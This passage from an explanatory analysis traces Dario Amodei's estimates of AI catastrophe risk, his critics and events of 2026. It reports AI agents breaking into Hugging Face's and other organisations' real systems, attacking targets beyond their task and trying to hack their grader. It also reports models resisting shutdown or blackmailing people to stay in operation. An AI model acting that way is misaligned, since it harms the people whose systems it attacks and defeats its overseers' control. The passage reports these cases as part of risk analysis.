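| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the usual safeguards | Laws and norms against using the military or spies on citizens, though some are eroding |
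| 3 | Non-democratic countries with large datacenters | They could seize the datacenters and run the AI in them | They mostly don't develop frontier models |
| 4 | AI companies | They have the models, the datacenters, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users | They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state |

In a footnote, Amodei explains why he fears large actors in this class but small ones in the previous class. An actor has to be stronger than everyone else to seize power, but it can cause destruction with just a weapon that is much harder to stop than to use.

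The second place for democracies is striking because in *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through AI. He still wants this, but he now compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and he wants strong oversight of autonomous weapons so that a handful of people can't command a drone army alone.

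Amodei doesn't think nuclear weapons would reliably deter an AI-backed conqueror. AI might find the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that detect a launch, and there might never be a clear moment to retaliate against a takeover by propaganda and surveillance. Other defenses would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's. Even a balance of power could leave the world divided among several dictatorships, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each too strong for its own people to overthrow.

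### Economic disruption: a harm in itself and a cause of others

Under the fourth heading, Amodei repeats his 2025 forecast about entry-level office jobs and explains that he was not claiming AI had already displaced them.

He then responds to the standard reassurance that workers have always recovered from new technology. In farming, machines first made workers more productive, which raised wages. Even when machines do 90 percent of a job, people can focus on the remaining 10 percent and produce ten times as much. Eventually machines did nearly all the farm work, and people moved to factories and later to offices. The share of Americans living on farms has fallen from 90 percent about 250 years ago to the low single digits.

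Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" that AI will be different. It is improving faster than people can retrain. It is also good at many kinds of mental work at once, so someone who loses a job in finance may find that AI has also replaced workers in consulting and law, and AI may take the new jobs too. It seems to be advancing from less skilled to more skilled work, which could leave people of lower intellectual ability with no jobs to move into. And when a model has a weakness that leaves some work for humans, developers often fix it within months.

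Some economists would answer that people can still trade with a more productive partner by doing whatever they are least bad at, a principle called comparative advantage. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even small transaction costs could make this trade pointless, and wages might be very low even if people still had something to trade. He accepts that some businesses will adopt AI slowly and that people may prefer a human for some tasks, but he expects these factors mostly to delay the problem.

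His other economic worry is the concentration of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American GDP, which would be some $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. If AI and chip companies earned $3 trillion a year, Amodei thinks personal fortunes could reach well into the trillions, and a few rich people could in effect control government policy. The public would have lost the economic leverage he described to Axios in May 2025. He considers this a third way for people to be disempowered, alongside losing control to AI and losing freedom to a government.

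Amodei calls the economic effects "grave problems in their own right", but he describes job loss as a painful shock that governments could soften with taxes on a much richer economy. He uses his strongest language for wealth concentration that would "break society". He also fears that the economic effects could cause public anger and perhaps civil unrest, and make every other AI danger harder to manage. On this account, unemployment alone would be a serious harm, and it could become a civilization-scale catastrophe if it destroyed democracy or weakened the response to other threats.

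### Indirect effects: the unknown remainder

Amodei's fifth class covers whatever might go wrong after people have dealt with the other four. Medicine might advance so quickly that people greatly extend their lives or raise their intelligence, and those with raised intelligence might turn out to be unstable or hungry for power. Software copies of human minds might become possible. Powerful AI might invent a religion and convert millions. People might let an AI tell them what to do and say at every moment, and they might live quite well but without freedom or pride in what they achieved. People might also lose their sense of purpose.

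Most of these outcomes wouldn't necessarily kill anyone, and he doesn't explain how any of them would become a catastrophe for civilization. He presents them only as examples of a larger group that he can't list, since it includes things he hasn't thought of. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that a complete disaster might well happen in a way nobody had anticipated. If his totals allow for such surprises, some would belong here and others, such as an unexpected failure of a model, under autonomy risk.

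### Remedies that work against each other

Kahn's headline recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Near the end, Amodei admits that some of these remedies conflict. If democracies take more time to build AI that won't threaten humanity, they may fall behind autocracies. If they build the AI tools they need to resist autocracies, their own governments may use those tools for tyranny. After AI-assisted terrorism, a frightened public might accept a surveillance state.

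Amodei calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", largely because, as he had told Ezra Klein, other countries would carry on. He sees no way to enforce an agreement with the authoritarian ones. He proposes denying China chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give democracies a lead. They could use part of that lead to build AI more carefully. In a footnote, he estimates that the lead could last a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own chips.

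Suppose, with made-up numbers and no overlap between the two dangers, that racing ahead carries a 12 percent risk from autonomy and a 4 percent risk of conquest by an autocracy. Suppose that slowing down halves the first risk but triples the second:

Racing: 12 + 4 = 16 percent

Slowing down: 6 + 12 = 18 percent

Slowing down with chip controls: 6 + 5 = 11 percent

Slowing down alone makes the world less safe in this example, and chip controls make it worthwhile. But if racing carried a 40 percent autonomy risk and slowing down halved it to 20, the result would change:

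Racing: 40 + 4 = 44 percent

Slowing down: 20 + 12 = 32 percent

People who consider AI takeover much more likely than Amodei does can therefore agree with everything he writes about autocracies and still want to slow AI development.

The risks affect one another, so reducing one part of a total like 25 percent could change the other parts.

### What "even likelihood" rules out

Amodei warns that the essay isn't meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood." He may mean only that he isn't calling any of these disasters more likely than not, or he may mean that readers shouldn't infer anything about probability from the essay.

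On either reading, the essay can't be used to divide up the 10–25 percent. Amodei doesn't rank the risks by probability, either in the order he lists the five classes or in his statement that seizure of power deserves more worry than destruction. The absence of a number doesn't show that he had abandoned, raised or lowered his 25 percent estimate. He comes closest to an overall estimate when he says that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. Someone could say that whether they put the probability of a good outcome at 75 percent or 95 percent.

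He doesn't keep strictly to his own warning, however. For each class he uses some words about likelihood:

| Class | What he is judging | His words |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risk | Some form of misalignment | "a real risk with a measurable probability" |
| Misuse for destruction | A major biological attack within a few years of its becoming widely possible | "a serious risk" |
| Misuse for seizing power | AI-enabled totalitarianism inside China | "may even be the default outcome" |
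| Economic disruption | Workers recovering roughly as they did from earlier technologies | "I would bet pretty strongly against it" |
| Indirect effects | Society failing to find a new sense of purpose | "always the risk" |

The strongest of these words are about jobs. To bet pretty strongly against a normal recovery, Amodei must have thought that an abnormal one was well over 50 percent likely once powerful AI arrived. Suppose he gave 80 percent to that and 80 percent to powerful AI arriving within a few years. The chance of both would be:

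0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, or 64 percent

That is far above the 25 percent he had given four months earlier for things going really, really badly. So unless he had become much more pessimistic since September, his estimate included at most the worst of the futures in which AI disrupts work more than earlier technologies did.

The same reasoning applies, with less certainty, to repression inside China. If Amodei considered it the most likely outcome and counted it as a catastrophe, his total would probably have to exceed 25 percent. But "may even be" is a weak claim, and he may not have had a definite probability in mind.

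### Is "autonomy" too soft a word?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the essay came from people who agree with Amodei that AI could kill everyone. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the world is on a path likely to end that way. He complains that "autonomy risks" sounds "very nice and civilized", and that readers who don't want to hear about AI takeover can easily miss that the phrase refers to it.

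Amodei is blunter in the body of the essay than in the heading. He writes that AI could take over the world, and mentions the extermination of humanity three times in one paragraph. But many people will know the essay only from summaries of its five headings, and for them the complaint is fair. "Autonomy risk" could mean a model that deletes some files or one that kills everyone, while "AI takeover" at least makes clear how bad the outcome would be.

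Mowshowitz also objects to Amodei's claim that the pessimists assume an AI with a single narrow goal. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, that an AI with a hundred goals would be just as dangerous. Writers use one goal in their examples because it is easier to explain. The objection is right on this point, because power is useful for almost any set of goals.

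It doesn't refute Amodei's other claim, that training can shape how a model acts as well as its goals. A person, for example, may see that robbing a bank would help pay the rent and never seriously consider it. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow such habits and act optimally. Amodei relies largely on how present models behave, while Mowshowitz relies on what he expects of much more powerful ones. Autonomy risk may be a modest part of the total if models keep their humanlike character as they improve, but it could be most of the total if they lose it.

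Mowshowitz finds it "curious" that Amodei puts AI companies fourth among those who might seize power. Amodei admits that ranking them is awkward for him as the head of one. He says he worries about groups with the most access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history of repression. AI companies have more access than anyone, and certainly more than a country that merely hosts other people's datacenters. He reasonably answers that a state can legally do many things a company can't. But a company that controlled a vastly superior AI might not need legal authority, and Amodei doesn't really explain why that possibility should come last.

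On economics, Mowshowitz would worry less about rich people than about AI systems that acquire wealth themselves. If these systems did most of the work and made most of the decisions, they could end up controlling the world's resources without attacking anyone. This outcome doesn't fit clearly into any of Amodei's five classes, because it would begin as economic disruption and end in much the same way as an AI takeover.

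### Those more worried than Amodei

Harlan Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Speaking for himself, he discussed the essay with the podcaster Liron Shapira in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. Stewart put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60 to 90 percent. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 percent if somebody built it with current techniques, and most of his hope came from the possibility that nobody would build it.

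Shapira said the essay had a "missing mood". Amodei expects superhuman AI within a few years and admits that developers can't reliably control what they build, but in Shapira's view he doesn't write like someone who thinks everybody might die. Stewart agreed and said "the house is on fire".

This criticism is a little unfair to Amodei's prose, since he tells readers that there is no time to lose and that humanity could "succumb to slavery and destruction". It applies better to his proposals, which are mainly chip controls, transparency laws and more research. He says there is a decent chance that governments will eventually need to do much more, but he wants stronger evidence first.

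Stewart's second complaint is that Amodei defines "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable, which Stewart said hardly anyone working on the problem believes. "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing," he told Shapira. Amodei's definition is wider than that. He uses the word for any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk, and he argues against claims that theory makes misalignment either probable or inevitable. He also acknowledges that many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years.

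Amodei names LeCun as someone who thinks AI won't turn against people, but he names no one on the pessimistic side, so he never says who the quasi-religious ones are. Stewart is right that this leaves nobody able to answer. A reader could easily conclude that anybody who puts the risk at 75 percent is a fanatic, though the essay doesn't argue against that number in particular.

Stewart also accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had good evidence otherwise. Now Amodei wants evidence of imminent danger before "much more significant action". The two statements are partly about different things, since the first set a rule for Anthropic's own conduct and the second comes from a discussion of what governments should impose on everyone. Amodei still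 says a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs. But he wants danger shown before governments go beyond limited rules, and someone who believes the first clear evidence might come too late has good reason to object.

Stewart was glad that the head of an AI company was explaining his views at all, and he agreed with the basic message that the stakes are very high and AI could end very badly.

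### Doubts about the premise

Quartz was skeptical for a different reason, calling the essay a positioning statement in which a billionaire asks society to restrain a technology his own company is racing to build. Amodei does have an interest in presenting Anthropic as the responsible company. That is a reason to check his claims about its safeguards, but it doesn't show that his account of the dangers is wrong.

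A short unsigned note, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, comes closer to saying he overstates the risks. It lists five abilities that a "country of geniuses" would need and says three still face significant obstacles: outperforming top humans in most fields, working alone for long periods, and coordinating many copies. It adds that he doesn't discuss whether models can generalize robustly or form a reliable picture of the world.

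Amodei's evidence on the second ability was modest. He cited an assessment by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. His definition of powerful AI requires completing days or weeks of work. He was relying on the trend of large improvements since 2024, which he acknowledged might not continue. Despite his pessimism, Mowshowitz put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 at less than 10 percent.

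Slower progress would reduce some of the risks more than others. An AI takeover, or a government's conquest of the world, would probably require most of the abilities the note lists. A terrorist would need much less. One model that could patiently explain laboratory work and notice what had gone wrong might be enough. Amodei thought unprotected models were already close to that.

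## February to November 2026: dispute, incidents and the call to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that people should probably worry substantially more about the use of AI to seize power than about terrorists. By September he was calling on the whole industry to slow down, mainly because developers might lose control of their models. In the months between, he refused the Pentagon two uses of Claude, and AI agents broke into real organizations' computers during tests. His attention shifted towards autonomy risk during the year, but it is less clear whether his probabilities did too.

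### Two dangers, in Ross Douthat's order

In February the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Amodei for his podcast *Interesting Times*. Douthat picked two dangers from the January essay to discuss, first misuse by authoritarian governments and then AI that goes rogue. Sozai's machine transcript of the episode, *Anthropic's CEO*, gives every speaker the same label, but the context makes it plain that Douthat chose the order, so the order is not evidence of how Amodei ranked the two dangers.

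Douthat asked why the United States and China couldn't negotiate limits on AI, as the Americans and Soviets had done with nuclear weapons. Amodei answered that countries will give up a weapon if it is horrifying and doesn't decide who wins, and said this was why they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. He thought a treaty requiring every developer to stop its models from helping to make such weapons was possible, and that even Russia and North Korea might sign it. He thought a treaty against building the next, more powerful model would be harder to reach, because such a model could decide which country leads the world. He would be "all for" a slowdown if both sides could verify it, but he didn't expect one.

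So in his view diplomacy could do much more about misuse for destruction than about the race for power. Even if the two dangers were equally likely today, their probabilities might be very different after ten years of good diplomacy.

On rogue AI, Douthat said trouble seemed bound to happen once millions of agents had people's passwords and bank accounts. He didn't necessarily mean extinction, and gave the example of a group of agents taking down the West Coast power grid. Amodei agreed that things would "definitely" go wrong, particularly if developers moved quickly. He expected something to go wrong with some company's system, though he hoped not with Anthropic's. He was close to certain that there would be an accident of some size, but that is almost no guide to the chance of a catastrophe.

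He also explained why the problem was still fairly manageable. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed after release, so its millions of working copies are in effect the same agent in different situations. Many researchers want models that keep learning on the job, but this would bring new alignment problems, because a model that behaved well on release could change afterwards. Amodei doubted that powerful AI would need this ability and suggested that developers might make their systems safer by leaving it out.

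Near the end, Douthat raised a subtler danger, that people may come to see AI systems as conscious and wiser than themselves, and let them take charge. Amodei wondered whether the difference between the good ending and some of the "subtle bad endings" might be relatively small. That fits poorly with his September 2025 answer, in which things go either really, really well or really, really badly. A world of healthy, comfortable people who no longer govern themselves could look much like his good outcome for years.

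### Ninety percent for powerful AI

Amodei also gave a new probability in February, though not of catastrophe. Patel records in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that Amodei was 90 percent confident that a "country of geniuses" would exist within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10 percent to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. The other half reflected his doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery.

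This number helps a little with the 25 percent. Suppose that estimate also covered about ten years, which he never said, and that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe. The risk if powerful AI does arrive would then be:

0.25 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.28, or 28 percent

The two figures are so close because Amodei thought powerful AI was very likely to arrive. At most 10 of the 75 percentage points on the good side could come from it not arriving, so at least 65 would have to come from people building it and things going well.

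### Two refusals to the Pentagon

Amodei repeated to Douthat his worry that a swarm of autonomous drones, unlike soldiers, might not refuse an illegal order. He also said that AI surveillance could make "a mockery of the Fourth Amendment", which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The law already lets the government record what people say in public places, he said, but without AI it can't make sense of it all.

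In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. He had ranked democracies second among the groups that might use AI to seize power. The refusals show that this was a practical worry about his own government, serious enough for him to quarrel with a powerful customer. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later included the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors.

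The refusal over surveillance is the clearer evidence, because the feared harm comes from a model doing exactly what officials ask. A weapon that fires without a human decision could serve a tyrant, but it could also hit the wrong people, so someone could refuse to supply it without fearing dictatorship.

In June, Amodei accepted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies may need such weapons against foreign enemies like the Russian army in Ukraine. He wanted their use at home banned, and courts or a legal review panel to be able to switch them off. He also proposed to stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies, and to give anyone facing government legal action access to AI as good as the government's.

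One objection to the refusals is that a private company has a good deal of power itself if it can decide what an elected government's army may do. Amodei concedes much of this in the June essay. He compares AI companies to the East India Company, a business that came to act like a state, and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. A refusal by one supplier also does little to prevent a dictatorship if the government can buy a similar model elsewhere, so his legal proposals probably matter more.

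### June: cyberattacks arrive first

In the June essay, Amodei also gave a new order in which the risks might arrive. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had proved that AI could threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind".

The order of severity was nearly the reverse. He wrote that AI-made biological weapons could threaten millions of people, while autonomous misbehavior could in extreme cases threaten "humanity itself". In a footnote he repeated that biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks. So the danger that had already arrived was the one least likely to reach the scale of his 2023 estimate. He still compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, but thought that perhaps relatively soon it would be more like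 nuclear material, a threat to humanity as well as to public safety.

Amodei wanted independent testers to examine powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model only if it failed on one of these four grounds. Automated research is on the list because it could speed up the other three, so it isn't a separate catastrophe.

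The four don't include unemployment or dictatorship, though he gives each its own section. They are probably left out because a tester can check whether a model helps to design a virus, but not whether a president will misuse it or whether accountants will find new jobs. For workers, he proposed measures such as insurance against falling wages and, if the losses prove permanent, a basic income.

His language about jobs was also milder than in January, when he said he would "bet pretty strongly" against a normal recovery. In June he saw "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts. The two statements aren't quite about the same event, since in June he assumed that people would try to prevent the job loss. Still, if lasting job loss is a decent possibility, the social collapse that might follow from it must be less likely than that.

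The essay also has a section on foreign powers. Patel had spent the last part of his interview asking why China and America couldn't both have a country of geniuses. Amodei answered in June that even a three-year lag could be ruinous. He compared a nation that far behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He gives no probability of catastrophe in the essay.

### The July break-ins

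In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Days later, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had also breached the real systems of three organizations, during evaluations that people had set up wrongly.

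These events are better evidence of autonomy risk than the blackmail experiments of 2025, because the victims were real. But a faulty test can mislead a model about what it may attack. If Claude mistook real computers for part of the exercise, whoever set it up bears much of the blame, and the model needn't have had any hostile aim. The incident would still be an accident in the sense that Amodei and his colleagues used in 2016. Such accidents grow more dangerous as models get better at hacking, even if their motives stay the same.

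Amodei found the OpenAI case more disturbing. He wrote that the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program grading them. He called the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere similar but less severe. Amodei has some reason to describe his own company's failure as milder, but he also said every developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

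### Which dangers justify slowing down

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which lists the risks near the beginning: losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Authoritarian governments aren't on that list, but he mentions them in the next paragraph as a reason not to stop building, since someone else would then have the technology.

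He then gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he thought this was only because the agents weren't capable enough, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage.

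Both reasons are about autonomy risk. Faster progress would also bring bioterrorism and job loss sooner, but Amodei writes here about control and wants to spend the extra time mostly on alignment. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also expected a slower pace to help with testing, more careful operations, and understanding what happens inside models.

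Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic used the same amount in 2023 as an example of a catastrophe, but it is far less than the harm to human civilization that Amodei attached to his 10–25 percent estimate. Losing the internet for months could be much worse than the dollar figure suggests if hospitals and food suppliers couldn't work without it. Amodei expects the damage to grow from there as AI becomes more powerful, so he sees the botnet as an early stage of the danger.

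He says a swarm "could be capable" of this in 6 to 12 months, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is to do it. He also gives no probability of catastrophe where he lists the risks and argues for slowing down. Newspapers repeated his older figure that month after his colleague Evan Hubinger published an estimate of the risk of extinction.

The essay does not necessarily show that loss of control had replaced dictatorship as Amodei's greatest fear. It lists loss of control first, and he thought the risk urgent enough to ask a whole industry to change course, but he was arguing for a slowdown, which helps more with loss of control than with dictatorship. He had told Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025, eight months after naming the abuse of power as his greatest worry, that poor control over more powerful models would make him call for a slowdown.

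By September 2026, he evidently believed that something close to this condition had come about. That is good evidence that he thought autonomy risk had become more urgent, and probably also more likely at the current pace. It doesn't show that autonomy risk was now the larger part of his total.

### From "untenable" to a slower pace

In January Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* objected that it may be as hard to predict whether countries can cooperate on a slowdown as whether AI will be misaligned. Amodei was quite sure about cooperation but open-minded about misalignment. His change of position eight months later suggests that he had been too sure about cooperation.

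The change is smaller than it looks, however. "Pacing", as he uses the word, doesn't mean that companies stop training models. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check what it actually does. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid it.
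3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

As in January, Amodei relied on chip controls to preserve the democracies' lead while they slowed down, and he added protection against model theft. But he now considered the slowdown necessary, and thought even a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong.

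Amodei explains in the essay that he didn't support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from the models of 2026, so he considers an extra year more valuable now. His support for slowing down therefore depends on more than the size of the risk. He could have put the risk at 25 percent throughout and still have opposed a pause in 2023 and supported a slower pace in 2026.

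### How Anthropic rates a single model

Anthropic rates some of these dangers separately when it releases a model. In the system card, or safety report, published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the company judged the model against its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and rated the risk from misalignment as "low". It had rated that risk "very low" for the earlier Opus 5.

These ratings don't show how much each kind of catastrophe contributes to Amodei's 25 percent. They concern one model, with its own abilities and safeguards, while his estimate includes any AI that anyone may build later, including companies less careful than Anthropic. He could consistently rate the risk from every current model "low" and still expect a one in four chance that things eventually go really, really badly.

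The two kinds of rating can't be compared either. A threshold for biological weapons concerns how much a model could help someone make one, while the misalignment rating concerns harm from the model's own behavior, whether or not anyone intends it. A model might be far past the biological threshold and still cause no deaths, because its filters worked or because no one tried to use it to make a weapon. The move from "very low" to "low" fits Amodei's growing concern about control, but Anthropic attached no percentage to either term.

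### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 in the filing by SpaceX, the rocket and AI company. Many of the risks are ordinary business ones, such as losing important staff, but Anthropic also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

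The "or" matters, because it suggests that the company thinks some disasters would be catastrophic without being existential. Amodei made room for the same difference in 2023 when he spoke of the scale of human civilization instead of extinction. The details of the filing in those two reports and in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* touch all four components:

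| Component | What Anthropic described to investors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risk | Models that resist shutdown, blackmail people to stay in operation, or do harm "at scale without human intervention" | CBS News, Ortutay |
| Misuse for destruction | Cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons | Hindustan Times |
| Misuse for seizing power | Governments that use AI for surveillance | Hindustan Times |
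| Economic disruption | Disruption like that from earlier technologies, "but greater in magnitude" | Hindustan Times |

Anthropic also told investors that if its models help build later ones, they might pass on flaws that people would find hard to detect or repair. Recursive self-improvement could in this way turn a small fault into a serious one.

The prospectus is weak evidence of what Amodei counts in his estimate. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Lawyers have an incentive to list every risk, however unlikely, because a company may be sued if one it left out comes true. Still, few companies warn that their own product might threaten humanity, and Anthropic's founders wrote in the same filing that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's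 benefits and avoid its dangers.

### "Grim cosmic dice"

On November 30 Amodei outlined what an AI law should contain in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Democrats were about to take control of Congress and had joined calls for such a law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei asked for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a requirement that safety keep up with ability.

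The speed limit is the most specific of these. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that each model could build the next one in 30 days. Without a limit there would be about 12 generations in a year:

365 ÷ 30 ≈ 12

With a 90-day wait before each round there would be about three:

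365 ÷ (30 + 90) ≈ 3

People would have three months to examine each model before it shaped the next. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Amodei opens the essay by rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He had made a similar objection to a fixed percentage on CNN in September. In the essay he adds that he already held this view before he founded Anthropic. If so, he held it when he gave all three of his public numbers. This is consistent, just as a doctor can tell a patient that one in four people with a disease die of it and also believe that this patient's chances depend mostly on the treatment.

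With the right choices, Amodei writes, people can make the risks "very small". If "very small" means 2 percent, and if he still held to 25 percent overall, the risk after the wrong choices must be high. Suppose the world has an even chance of choosing rightly:

(0.25 − 0.50 × 0.02) ÷ 0.50 = 0.48, or 48 percent

If the chance of choosing rightly is 75 percent, the risk after choosing wrongly has to be higher still:

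(0.25 − 0.75 × 0.02) ÷ 0.25 = 0.94, or 94 percent

Amodei may no longer have held to 25 percent. But that number is consistent with "very small" only if bad choices would be extremely dangerous or people will probably make them.

His examples in this passage are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which depend largely on what developers do. A developer can test its safeguards and hold back a model that looks dangerous, but it has much less influence over a foreign government that builds its own AI to watch its citizens. The claim that good choices can make the risks very small is therefore more plausible for the dangers he lists than for surveillance by a foreign government, unless those choices include the Chinese government's.

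Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the claim even for loss of control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he complains that Amodei asserts it without argument, and has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI to set an example. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, careful work by the developers would not be enough to make the risk small.

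Representative Greg Casar shared this worry. On the evening Amodei's essay came out, he posted about his and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

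## What the totals allow for each catastrophe

Amodei seems never to have said publicly how his 10–25 percent divides among the separate dangers. If we treat the total as the probability that at least one of them happens on a catastrophic scale, it still sets some limits on the probability of each.

### Highest and lowest shares

Call the total T, and suppose it covers n kinds of catastrophe with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Then:

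largest p ≤ T ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The probability of any one catastrophe can't exceed the total, because any one of them is enough to make things go wrong. Someone who puts AI takeover at 30 percent can't put "takeover, pandemic or dictatorship" at 25 percent. The separate probabilities must also add up to at least the total, because adding them counts every bad future at least once, and counts a future with two of the catastrophes twice.

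This gives a minimum for the largest component. If four components were all below 6.25 percent, they would add up to less than 25 percent, so at least one of them must be 6.25 percent or more. In general the largest is at least T ÷ n:

| Components in the total | Largest is at least, if T is 10 percent | Largest is at least, if T is 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 4 | 2.5 percent | 6.25 percent |

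The minimums apply only to the largest component, and the others could be close to zero. They also assume the list is complete. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that a disaster might well come in a way nobody had anticipated. If such surprises count as a fifth component, the minimums fall to 2 and 5 percent.

A total of 25 percent is therefore consistent with either a 0.1 percent or a 25 percent chance of a catastrophic biological attack. A journalist who writes that Amodei sees a 25 percent chance of AI takeover has picked the highest value the total allows.

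### Three independent risks

The simplest way to combine risks is to assume that they are independent, so that one catastrophe makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of avoiding all of them is then the product of the chances of avoiding each, and the total is whatever remains:

T = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Three equal risks of about 9.1 percent give 25 percent. So do risks of 15, 8 and 4.1 percent:

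1 − 0.85 × 0.92 × 0.959 ≈ 0.25

The order makes no difference to the result. All the numbers in this table are illustrations, and none of them is Amodei's view:

| Autonomy risk | Misuse for destruction | Misuse for seizing power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 percent | 9.1 percent | 9.1 percent | 25 percent |
| 15 percent | 8 percent | 4.1 percent | 25 percent |
| 4.1 percent | 15 percent | 8 percent | 25 percent |
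| 8 percent | 4.1 percent | 15 percent | 25 percent |

Four people with these beliefs would all tell an interviewer "25 percent", and nobody could tell from that answer which danger each thought most likely.

### Overlapping and opposed risks

The dangers are probably not independent. Careless companies would make several of them more likely at once. Suppose the world has an even chance of being careful, in which case nothing terrible happens, or careless, in which case each of three catastrophes has a 20 percent chance. Each then has a 10 percent chance overall, and the total is:

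0.5 × (1 − 0.8³) ≈ 0.24, or 24 percent

Three independent risks of 10 percent each would give a 27 percent chance of at least one disaster. The total here is lower because the disasters tend to happen in the same futures.

A single event can also belong to two components, as when a dictator loses control of the AI systems that brought him to power. If autonomy risk and seizure of power each had a 15 percent chance, and 5 points of each came from events like this one, the total would be:

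15 + 15 − 5 = 25 percent

Stopping every would-be dictator would then lower the total by only 10 points if the misaligned systems would have broken free anyway.

Reducing some other risks increases others. Amodei described such trade-offs in his January 2026 essay and again on CNN that September. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he said that if developers go too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", which would also make the chance of things going wrong very high.

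Suppose fast development carries a 20 percent risk of losing control and a 5 percent risk of the wrong people taking charge, and slow development carries the reverse. If the two catastrophes don't overlap, the total is 25 percent either way. A person could change their mind about which pace the world will choose, and so about which catastrophe is more likely, and still give the same number.

### Adding job loss to the same total

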